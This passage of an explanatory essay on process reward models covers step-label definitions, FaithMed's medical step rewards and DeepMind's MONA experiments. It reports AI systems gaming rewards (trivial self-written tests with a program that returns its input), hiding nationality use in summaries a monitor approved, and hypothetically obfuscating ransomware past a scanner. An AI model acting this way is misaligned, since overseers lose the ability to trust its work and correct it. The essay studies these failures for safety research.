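The researchers work with the logarithms of these scores, which doesn't change their order. They also have the model mark several solutions in one sequence, because language models tend to judge more reliably when they can compare cases. A PRM trained on these joint scores located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same model judging one solution at a time. However, joint marking could give a misleadingly high score to labels that placed the error at the same position in every solution, whether or not those labels were right, and the researchers had to correct for this.

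This judge marks each step without seeing the reference answer or the later steps of the solution. Of the labels discussed here, its labels are therefore the closest to judgments made without knowledge of the result. They are still a model's judgments of correctness and involve no human approval. Other pipelines give the judge more information, such as the correct answer or, in medicine, a written clinical method.

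### Rival definitions in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still use "PRM" for models with quite different targets. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label whether the solution so far contains an error. This is equivalent to labeling the position of the first error, as Gadetsky and colleagues do. Jia and colleagues object to rollout labels because they depend on how later continuations turn out, which makes the error hard to locate.

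*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution so far. Its training data record how many of 16 continuations from a step reached the correct answer. The paper mainly addresses the noise in these counts, since another 16 continuations from the same step could give a different count. Its process reward model therefore predicts both a success probability and how reliable that prediction is. Using both raised the accuracy of best-of-16 selection by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

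Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its score partway through a response predicts its score at the end. He acknowledges that this captures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality". In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers are correct. Nikulkov still tests a mathematical version as a process reward model on *ProcessBench*, where it scores 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on step labels.

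A third definition appeared in September. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, call a partial solution valid if it contains no *unresolved* error, so a later step can restore validity. The three definitions give different labels to a solution of the counting problem that corrects itself:

| What the label records | After "70 numbers qualify" | After "that counts ten of them twice, so 60 qualify" |
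|---|---|---|
| Whether an error has occurred so far | Yes | Yes |
| The chance of a right final answer | 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| Whether an error remains unresolved | Yes | No |

None of these labels would change if a person disliked the method.

A paper's definition of a step label can also differ from the labels in its training data. Jia and colleagues define their label by errors in the steps, but they train on final answers alone, assuming that a solution reaches a wrong answer exactly when one of its steps is wrong. This assumption fails for a solution with a trace error, which has a wrong step but a correct answer, so all of its steps count as correct in their training data.

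Gan and colleagues have a similar difficulty with repairs. Their model estimates, for each step, a probability $b_t$ that it breaks a valid solution and a probability $r_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability $g_t$ that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - g_{t-1})\,r_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

If the false count of 70 has a break probability of 0.9, validity falls to 0.1. If the correction has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05, validity rises to about 0.91. The human labels come from a fifth of PRM800K. But OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first bad step, so their ratings contain almost no examples of a repair. The model has to learn to recognize repairs mainly from its other training data, solutions labelled by their final answers.

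## Medical reasoning scored against a written method

Mathematicians have no official procedure for solving problems, so the labellers of the earlier datasets had no agreed method to judge solutions against. Medicine has several such procedures, including evidence-based practice, in which a clinician turns an uncertainty into an answerable question, searches for evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and evaluates how well the process went. Dawes, Summerskill and colleagues (2005), in *Sicily statement on evidence-based practice*, set out these five steps as the basis for training health professionals. They sent a draft to all 86 people who had attended a conference on teaching the subject, and approved the final text by consensus.

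In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow a version of this sequence, which they call Ask, Acquire, Appraise, Apply and Assess. *FaithMed* comes closer than the mathematics datasets to rewarding a method that people approved beforehand.

### How FaithMed scores a step

The model answers medical examination questions. At each turn, it writes reasoning and then either searches a medical library or gives its answer. The library holds research abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks and encyclopedia articles. The criteria depend on what the model is doing.

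| Step | Stage of the method | One of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The first step | Ask | The model narrows the problem to a specific question. |
| Any search | Acquire | The search targets a gap that the model has just identified. |
| Any step after a search has returned evidence | Appraise and Apply | Claims match the passages they cite (Appraise). The model compares a passage's patients with this patient (Apply). |
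| The answer | Assess | The model admits uncertainty when the evidence is weak. |

A step can belong to several rows. A second search, for example, counts towards Acquire, Appraise and Apply.

The researchers worked with clinicians to develop 26 initial criteria. A language model then scored 300 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 against them. The researchers dropped criteria that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of solutions met, and had a language model merge overlapping criteria and rewrite those that seldom applied. This left 15 criteria, which a medical expert reviewed and edited.

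Dropping criteria that nearly every solution meets makes sense for training, because they can't distinguish one attempt from another. But this selects criteria by how well they rank solutions rather than by clinical importance. If DeepSeek-R1's solutions always included some vital precaution, the criterion for it would be dropped, even though a smaller model might omit that precaution.

During training, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite marks each criterion as met or unmet. It is given the step, the evidence from the preceding search and the criteria that apply, but not the correct answer, which OpenAI's labellers had. The last step includes the model's answer, which Gemini therefore can't compare with the correct one.

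Training combines these marks with a reward for the final answer. For step $k$ of attempt $i$, the training signal is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^{P}.$$

The outcome term $A_i^{O}$ compares the attempt's final answer with those of the other attempts at the same question, and is the same for every step of the attempt. The process term $A_{i,k}^{P}$ compares the step's marks with those of steps in other attempts where similar evidence was available. Both terms are in standard deviations, so the final answer has about twenty times the weight of the step's marks.

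If seven of eight attempts at a question are right, every step of a right attempt has an outcome term of about +0.38. Even if one such attempt's first step followed the method far worse than the other seven first steps, the process term could subtract at most 0.13, so training would still reinforce that step. The marks determine the direction of training only when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, because the outcome term is then zero. This probably happens often on very easy and very hard questions, which may explain why such a small weight has any effect.

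### What the step reward added

The researchers tested two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on seven medical benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy. "Imitation" means the model first learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, no search | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| None, with documents retrieved beforehand | 40.3% | 50.1% |
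| None, with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Final-answer reward | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final-answer reward and one process score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final-answer reward and step reward | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward and step reward | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Removing the step reward lowered the smaller model's score by 6.8 points and the larger model's by 4.7, an average of 5.8. The paper's introduction gives 10.8%, which does not match its results. After imitation, removing the step reward lowered scores by only 1.1 and 2.1 points, perhaps because the model had already learned much of the procedure from DeepSeek-R1.

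The gains were also uneven. On the larger model, more than half the improvement came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On a set of general health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. No run used the step reward alone, so the experiments can't show whether a model that learned only to follow the method would also reach the right answers.

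FaithMed made the models meet more of the criteria. For the larger model, the average score rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100 on Appraise and from 9.0 to 19.1 on Assess. When the researchers left one stage out of the smaller model's reward, the score for that stage usually fell the most. For instance, removing the Apply criteria lowered the Apply score by 8.5 points.

These scores appear to come from the same Gemini model that gave the rewards, so they would also rise if the models had learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. A newer Gemini model agreed with 80% of the judge's verdicts, with a kappa of 0.52, but two models from one family may well make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's marks with clinicians' marks.

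### Checking a fact and checking a procedure

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had earlier used medical guidelines for a different purpose. In *Med-PRM*, they trained a PRM to check each step of a solution against passages from guidelines, textbooks and other references. In one example, a solution includes the claim that a blockage in a fetus's urinary tract can cause too much amniotic fluid. According to a retrieved passage, it causes too little, and Med-PRM's score drops sharply at that step.

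This method checks whether each step is correct against reference material, so a true claim passes even if the solver recalled it from memory. By contrast, under one of FaithMed's Apply criteria, a model that rules out an answer option from memory gets no credit, even if what it remembers is true, because it has to cite retrieved evidence.

A FaithMed example about SIRS, a set of signs of inflammation throughout the body, shows the reverse case. The question depends on how many of the signs a patient has. The trained model identifies the need for exact thresholds before counting and searches for them. The untrained model starts by searching for the patient's underlying disease. A fact-checker would find little wrong with that step, but it is a poor search because the results are unlikely to settle the question. The researchers picked good responses from one model and poor ones from the other,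 so the pair illustrates the criterion but does not test it.

The two systems also differ in what the judge knows.

| | Med-PRM's training labels | FaithMed's step scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged? | Whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the medical evidence | Whether the step follows the method |
| Who judges? | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
| With how much of the solution? | All of it | The current step, without later ones |
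| With what knowledge of the result? | The correct answer and the solution's answer | At the last step, the solution's answer only |

The prompt for Med-PRM's judge describes the solutions as wrong and requires a 0 for any explanation that does not match the correct answer. A step that suspects the wrong disease early on could therefore get a 0 even if the suspicion was reasonable at that point. The PRM trained on these labels is not given the answer, but it can learn any bias they contain.

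Even so, the labels are much closer to expert opinion than rollout labels are. Two senior medical students marked 180 steps, and a physician settled their disagreements. On difficult questions, Med-PRM's labels had a correlation of 0.71 with these marks, compared with 0.34 for soft rollout labels and 0.31 for hard rollout labels. The PRM was also better at choosing from 64 solutions by a small Llama model, with an average accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote and 69.0% for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels.

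### Advantages of a written standard

Written standards are cheap to apply. Yun and colleagues labeled their whole training set for about $20, and FaithMed uses one call to an inexpensive model per step. FaithMed's judge needs only the step, the evidence and a page or two of criteria, unlike Byrnes's overworked auditor.

Written criteria can also be public. The FaithMed paper includes its 15 criteria, with examples of what meets each one, so a physician who thinks a criterion is foolish can point to the sentence. A PRM's learned standard for a good step isn't written down, so nobody can criticize it this way. The researchers also fixed FaithMed's criteria before the training runs, so no judge could relax them for an attempt that happened to succeed.

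A program can score reasoning against a written method if the method is precise enough. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses a tool that reviewers use to assess whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. The tool has a fixed series of questions, and rules that turn the answers into a risk rating. The program rewards a model for taking the questions in the right order, answering each correctly and reaching the right rating.

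On the main test, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 81.5% when only the rating earned a reward. The advantage was 2.1 and 3.9 points on two other tests. But the reference answers to the individual questions came from a large Llama model, so the program applies the rules exactly to a model's interpretation of each trial.

### Form without substance

Several of FaithMed's criteria reward visible signs of good practice, which a model may be able to produce without following the practice. The clearest example is a criterion meant to prevent a common mistake among doctors, settling on a diagnosis too early. It requires a "visible self-correction pattern" in which the model names a tempting answer, cites the clue against it and switches to a better one. A model whose first diagnosis is right fails this criterion unless it invents a mistake to correct.

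Other criteria are harder to fake. The citation criterion requires the judge to compare each cited claim with the passage and check that the claim does not reverse cause and effect. Another criterion gives no credit for a search done only for show after the model has reached its conclusion, but the judge has only the model's own account of why it searched. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

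Something similar has happened where criteria provide the whole reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give medical answers, which a strong model judged against checklists. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the checklists' weight was for things an answer should include, which are easier to list than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

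Adding up points makes this worse, because points for easy criteria can make up for failing a vital one. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on summed medical criteria answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. It failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Across all cases, the score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 during training. When the researchers gave credit for a group of criteria only if all of them were met, and listed faults that would void a group's credit, the score after training was 36.8.

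FaithMed is less exposed to this because the step reward has a small weight and the final answer has to match an answer key. But it also combines separate marks into one score, so naming a trade-off can make up for the marks a step loses by misreporting a source.

Skipped steps are also hard for any judge of procedure to catch, because there is no text to mark. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. A PRM trained on such examples identified the first error in 89.0% of faulty solutions, but it missed nearly half of the errors made by deleting a prerequisite step and about a third of those made by removing a safety check.

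### Approval of a method and approval of its use

The conference delegates endorsed the five steps as a general method years before anyone trained FaithMed, and without knowing how any of its cases would turn out. They did not approve how FaithMed applies the method in a given case, just as a hospital that adopts a protocol for chest pain has not approved what each doctor does with it. Only Gemini reads the individual reasoning steps in FaithMed's training, whereas Byrnes's boss reads the actual email.

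The delegates also assumed that a clinician would be using the method. Dawes and colleagues write that applying evidence takes tacit knowledge, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a child is seriously ill, and that often no "correct" decision exists. They want patients to make the decisions, informed by those who treat them. FaithMed's examination questions have a single right answer and no patient to consult. For the delegates, the last stage meant reviewing one's own performance, while FaithMed's Assess criteria cover doubts, corrections and trade-offs in the text of the answer. The medical expert who edited the 15 criteria endorsed something much closer to what FaithMed rewards, but this was one person, who approved the wording of the criteria and not how the model used them.

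The twenty-to-one weighting is a bigger problem for the argument about gamed outcome measures than the absence of a person, because it means the outcome measure mostly determines what the model learns. This is fairly harmless with an examination key, which is hard to game. If a hospital replaced the key with patient satisfaction or length of stay, a model could learn to game that measure while its steps still looked like evidence-based practice.

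FaithMed's judge evaluates steps without access to the correct answer or the later steps, as a person endorsing a step in advance would have to. Researchers could show clinicians a sample of the proposed searches and answers under the same conditions and ask whether they would approve each one for the patient.

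## Correct tests that let bad code pass

An examination key like FaithMed's is hard to game. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a programming task whose measure of success is much easier to game, because the model writes part of it. The model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and its score depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. For a program that sorts lists, one test might check that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, and another that 1, 2, 3 stays the same. Both tests are correct, but a program that returns its input unchanged passes the second.

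Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps that work together, none of which is enough alone. For example, a model might write easy tests and then a program that does nothing. The tests earn no extra reward by themselves, and the program would fail proper tests.

### How the task scores each step

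The model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the problems are short Python exercises, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem has ten to twenty reference tests that are hidden from the model. The task stands in for work such as research or large software projects, where people can only partly judge the result and may depend on an AI system to help measure it.

In the first step, the model writes ten tests. A second copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which stays fixed during training, judges each test separately. A test gets 1 point if its input is allowed and its expected output is right, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. According to the judge's instructions, the average represents "the overall quality and effectiveness of the provided test suite". But the scoring ignores coverage, which is how well the tests represent the inputs the program must handle, so ten copies of one correct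 test would get full marks. Farquhar and colleagues left coverage out to imitate an overseer who can check only part of the work.

In the second step, the model reads the problem and its own tests, then writes the program. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program.

The judge's label is thus a step-correctness label produced by a model. The judge marks the tests before any program exists, so the label can't depend on how the program turns out, but nobody is asked whether a sensible programmer would choose these tests.

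Gemini 1.5 Flash had already been trained so much on similar exercises that more training would hardly have improved it. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably subtly changes what the model tries during training.

### Two kinds of training with the same labels

The researchers trained the model in two ways, with ten random seeds for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning let the program's score reinforce the tests that came before it. In the other method, MONA, only the tests' own score could reinforce them. Both methods used the same scores.

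Early in training, the model made plain mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the task was to return the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word in a string, the ordinary version tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA version also tested sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. Both sets of tests contained some wrong expected outputs.

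By about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was cheating. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stays unchanged, and then wrote a program that returned its input. The MONA version used Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary version settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

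Ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the reference tests, and MONA's were better. Farquhar and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating final scores, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction. They also confirmed that the MONA version tried the cheat during training but did not learn it.

The length penalty helps explain why the ordinary version left out the sorting. Returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016, and both programs pass ten copies of the easy test. Given the same ten tests, a model trained with MONA would also get a slightly higher reward for the shorter, wrong program. The MONA model wrote good programs because its training had not pushed it towards such tests.

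### The MONA objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is the one that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what may happen next. A good score for the program reinforces the tests through the second term.

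Myopic optimization drops that term and maximizes $r(s_i,a_i)$ alone. This removes the incentive to prepare a later cheat, but also any reward for preparing something useful. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

The first part, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take actions that help later, provided the overseer can see beforehand why they would.

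This invented example, which ignores the length penalty and sets $\gamma$ to 1, shows what each term does. Suppose the model can write either trivial or thorough tests for the sorting problem, and every test is correct. Both sets earn the full test score, 0.1 after weighting. The model's programs pass every trivial test and earn 1.0, but they pass 70% of the thorough tests on average and earn 0.7. An approver who considers coverage gives the thorough tests a bonus of 0.2.

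| What training maximizes when the model writes tests | Trivial tests | Thorough tests | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary total | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | Trivial |
| Myopic reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Myopic reward plus approval (MONA) | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | Thorough |
| Ordinary total plus approval | 1.1 + 0 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | Trivial |

DeepMind's experiment corresponds to the first two rows. Farquhar and colleagues count the judge's score as approval because good tests help with the real goal only indirectly. However, the score could not distinguish trivial tests from thorough ones. The MONA version probably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to do so and nothing in the training discouraged it. The experiment is good evidence that a short horizon can prevent this cheat, but it doesn't test whether an approver who considers coverage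 would improve the tests further.

### Theorem 3.1

The paper's main theorem is about what an agent has an incentive to control. Its proof uses a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one affects another. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective.

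In the programming task, the tests affect what the model reads in the second step, which affects the program and its score. Ordinary training uses that score when teaching the model to write tests, so the model can be rewarded for tests that raise the program's score. MONA doesn't use the score for this purpose, although the tests still affect it.

Theorem 3.1 generalizes this. When an ordinary agent takes action $a_i$, it has an incentive to control the immediate state $s_i$, every later state, and all rewards from then on. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only $s_i$ and the two parts of its immediate reward, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Because $r^A_i$ is the approval reward, a MONA agent can still gain by making poor tests look thorough to the approver.

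The theorem describes the incentives that training creates, and a system may cheat for other reasons. Other training might have given it a character that inclines it to cheat. It might also stumble on a first step that happens both to look good and to set up a later cheat. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for cheats, and they say that MONA offers no guarantee.

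### The training horizon

The last row of the table shows why a better label may not be enough. The approver has noticed the poor coverage and gives thorough tests a bonus of 0.2, but ordinary training still favours trivial tests because they gain 0.3 later. The approver would have to set the bonus above 0.3, and would rarely know that figure in advance. Under MONA, any bonus above zero is enough to make training favour thorough tests.

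A series of correct steps can therefore amount to a cheat, and rewarding better steps doesn't reliably prevent this if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that process supervision, as usually practised, adds step rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning and so encourages a process that looks good and achieves a high final score, and an undetected cheat can do both. Anyone who bases a safety argument on step labels has to specify how far back later rewards can reinforce earlier steps, as well as what the labels record.

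Developers using MONA also have to specify what counts as one step. If they treated the tests and the program as a single step, both scores would be immediate and MONA would encourage the same cheat as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough that an evaluator can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. A step might be one turn of dialogue or one request to a website.

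Developers can also choose a horizon between the two extremes, counting the next few rewards and relying on approval for the rest. A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunity for multi-step cheating, but not always. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Other researchers have changed how training combines step rewards instead of shortening the horizon. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work that traced much of the reward hacking with PRMs to the usual practice of summing future step rewards. Using the lowest future reward instead reduced the problem substantially. This helps when high-scoring steps would otherwise make up for a bad one, but it wouldn't fix the sorting example. If both steps are scored from 0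 to 1, the lowest score is 1.0 with trivial tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so training would still favor the trivial tests.

### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimization, argued in 2020 that it makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety.

In ordinary training, a supervisor only has to recognize a good outcome, and the system works out which actions led to it. In myopic training, the supervisor has to know how valuable each action is when the system takes it. A program can tell who won a game of Go, but rating each of AlphaGo's moves in advance would have required understanding Go about as well as AlphaGo did. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

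Ngo also pointed out that myopia makes no difference in principle, provided the system can't tamper with its training. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, ordinary training favours the same actions if the reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is an action available there. In the sorting example, the approval for the first step is 0.1 for trivial tests and 0.3 for thorough ones, and the best value at the second step is 1.0 or 0.7. The new first-step rewards are therefore 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Adding the second-step rewards gives totals of 0.1 and 0.3, exactly as under MONA. The formula works by subtracting in advance whatever the later step will earn.

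The equivalence also works in the other direction. If the approver set the approval equal to the total reward expected later, trivial tests would score 1.1 and thorough ones 0.8, and myopic training would teach the model to write trivial tests. This objection seems right, but it does not undermine DeepMind's result. The judge's score for the tests did not depend on the program's score, so shortening the horizon did change what training rewarded.

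Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph properly, a supervisor has to predict the later ones, and predicting them in enough detail could expose the supervisor to the propaganda. A supervisor who predicts in less detail will be harder to manipulate but worse at rewarding plans that depend on detail, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

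Defenders of myopic training reply with Christiano's point that mistakes in approval tend to have milder effects. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a boat in a video game circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. A person approving each turn of the wheel would be unlikely to have encouraged that, even with a poor idea of how to win.

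The strength of Ngo's objection depends largely on how easily people can judge a method before seeing its result. A programmer can reject ten identical tests at a glance, without predicting anything about the program. The objection is much stronger for an unusual move in Go or an early decision in a long research project.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't address cheating that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model can write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. Thorough tests don't prevent this, because the model can see them when it writes the program. The researchers saw the model do this in some cases, but the length penalty made it not worth doing. Ten rules that each match an input to its output, at 40 characters per rule, would reduce the reward by 0.8, which is most of what a program can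 get.

MONA also loses good strategies that people can't foresee. A programming agent might discover that building a small simulator first makes later bugs easier to find. If its reviewers consider that a waste of time, MONA will discourage it however well it works. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA.

A system trained with MONA can still do better than the expert its approval is based on. Suppose the approver rates each action by how well a particular expert would do from the resulting position. If training works perfectly, the system will do at least as well as the expert, and it can do better by choosing actions that the expert would have overlooked but that leave the expert better placed. With ideal approval, it would do as well as any system could. These mathematical results assume that the approval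 is accurate, and they don't make such approval easier to obtain.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They thought the possible damage was still limited, and advised developers to start with more monitoring. But they warned against using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a system against its monitor. Suppose an agent learns to make money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Further training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to compress the code unless an overseer thought compression was useful.

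Reward hacking has since become more pressing. According to Rogero, several sources found in 2026 that models' exploits were more complex and involved more steps. One model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. These findings make the early advice look dated, though they don't show that MONA would work on such systems.

The evidence on language models still comes mainly from DeepMind's own short tasks, including one about loan decisions. The researchers had to work to make cheating appear. In early versions of the programming task, the model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary training and MONA both produced acceptable behaviour. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to bidding up to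 their limits, as they did under MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later ran a test in a small simulated grid instead of on a language model. It replaced the perfect approval in DeepMind's version with approval predicted by a trained classifier. The best agent trained this way never cheated in the test, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, whereas DeepMind's runs had about a million, so the shortfall may come largely from too little training.

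## Approval that depends on the outcome

MONA stops the reward for a later step from reinforcing an earlier one, but somebody still has to supply the approval for the earlier step. In their task about loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues based that approval on how well the task went when it was allowed to continue, and the cheating that MONA had prevented came back.

### The loan task

The model first reads an application for a $5,000 loan and summarizes the relevant facts, leaving out the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application based only on that summary. The task represents situations where a system seems to follow an approved process but bases its decisions on something else.

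A program generates the applications. It gives each applicant an income, and expenses that differ from that income by a random amount, typically about a tenth of it. It labels the application "accept" if income exceeds expenses and "reject" if not, then flips 30% of the labels at random. Finally, it assigns nationalities to match the final labels, so that every applicant the model should accept is Welsh and every applicant it should reject is English. Cash flow therefore predicts the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it.

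A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other decision earns −1. The best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, though a model that used it could earn 1. The researchers wanted the model to average 0.4 without using nationality, so a score well above that is a sign of cheating.

The label for the summary comes from a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that stays fixed during training. This rater scores how far the summary discusses or hints at nationality, from 0 for no reference to 10 for an explicit reference that forms part of the advice, and each point lowers the model's reward by 0.1. The rater is given only the summary, so its score can't depend on the decision. The score measures only references to nationality, so even a useless summary gets no penalty if it avoids the subject. The rating involves no human approval.

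Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same scores for both and five random seeds for each. The rater almost never penalized the summaries under either method. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the ordinary model scored well above that, which it could not have done from cash flow alone. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary model's score fell steeply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model's decisions had still used information about nationality, which reached them through summaries the rater had approved.

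The pressure to cheat came from the reward for the decision, and removing the penalty for discussing nationality would probably not have helped. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. But when they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty in one experiment, so that the model earned more for discussing nationality, the ordinary model still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped what it tried.

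### Letting a frozen model finish the task

In another experiment, the researchers kept MONA's short horizon but changed where the approval came from. A frozen model, which does not learn during training, read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

This seems a reasonable way to measure whether a summary is useful. It also keeps the model in training from coordinating with its own later steps, because a separate model makes the decision that counts. Farquhar and colleagues note that this resembles decoupled approval, which also separates what the system does from what its feedback is about.

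When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications again, the decisions changed too. The model had quickly learned to write summaries that let nationality influence the decision, although its training did not extend beyond the summary.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let $q$ be the chance that the frozen model's decision matches the label. The expected approval for the summary is

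$$r^A = q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1.$$

This is a success estimate on a different scale, with the frozen model as the completer. Suppose the frozen model decides correctly 60% of the time from a neutral summary, and 75% of the time from one that carries some information about nationality. The approvals are 0.2 and 0.5, so myopic training favours the second summary. The rater would have given both summaries the same score, and training would have had no reason to prefer either. (The 75% is invented. The 60% is close to what the researchers' results imply for summaries by the MONA model.)

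The frozen model's approval therefore rewards whatever produces the right decision, whether or not anyone understands why it works. The rater's score didn't depend on the decision, so the rater could avoid this problem without being smarter.

MONA's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nothing after the first step affects that step's approval. The frozen model violates this assumption because the summary affects a decision, which then affects the summary's approval. Shortening the horizon removes later rewards from the training objective, but not a later reward that developers have already included in the label.

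Another test helps explain why the summaries could still influence a frozen model. The researchers took summaries from different points in ordinary training and had a frozen model make decisions based on them. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the model that had written the summaries, so the summaries were already influencing a model that had never trained with them. Later the trained model did better, which suggests that its summarizing and deciding steps had adapted to each other. Freezing the decision-maker prevents that adaptation but not the earlier kind of influence.

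The experiment also changes how to read the proof that a MONA system can match or beat the expert behind its approval. Here the expert is the frozen model. In the proof, performing well means getting a high measured reward, but in the loan task the researchers didn't want the model to maximize that reward.

### The step labels this rules out

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their rule against observing an action's consequences excludes several methods of labeling steps automatically, including the rollouts used in *Math-Shepherd*. In a post introducing the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the excluded labels as process rewards that developers have "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

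School mathematics hardly needs such a strict rule, because reaching the reference answer is a sound goal there. The same recipe becomes a problem when developers use it for an agent that writes to customers or handles loan applications, where a high score can differ from a good result. They could train the agent myopically on what they call a process reward model and still be rewarding it for outcomes.

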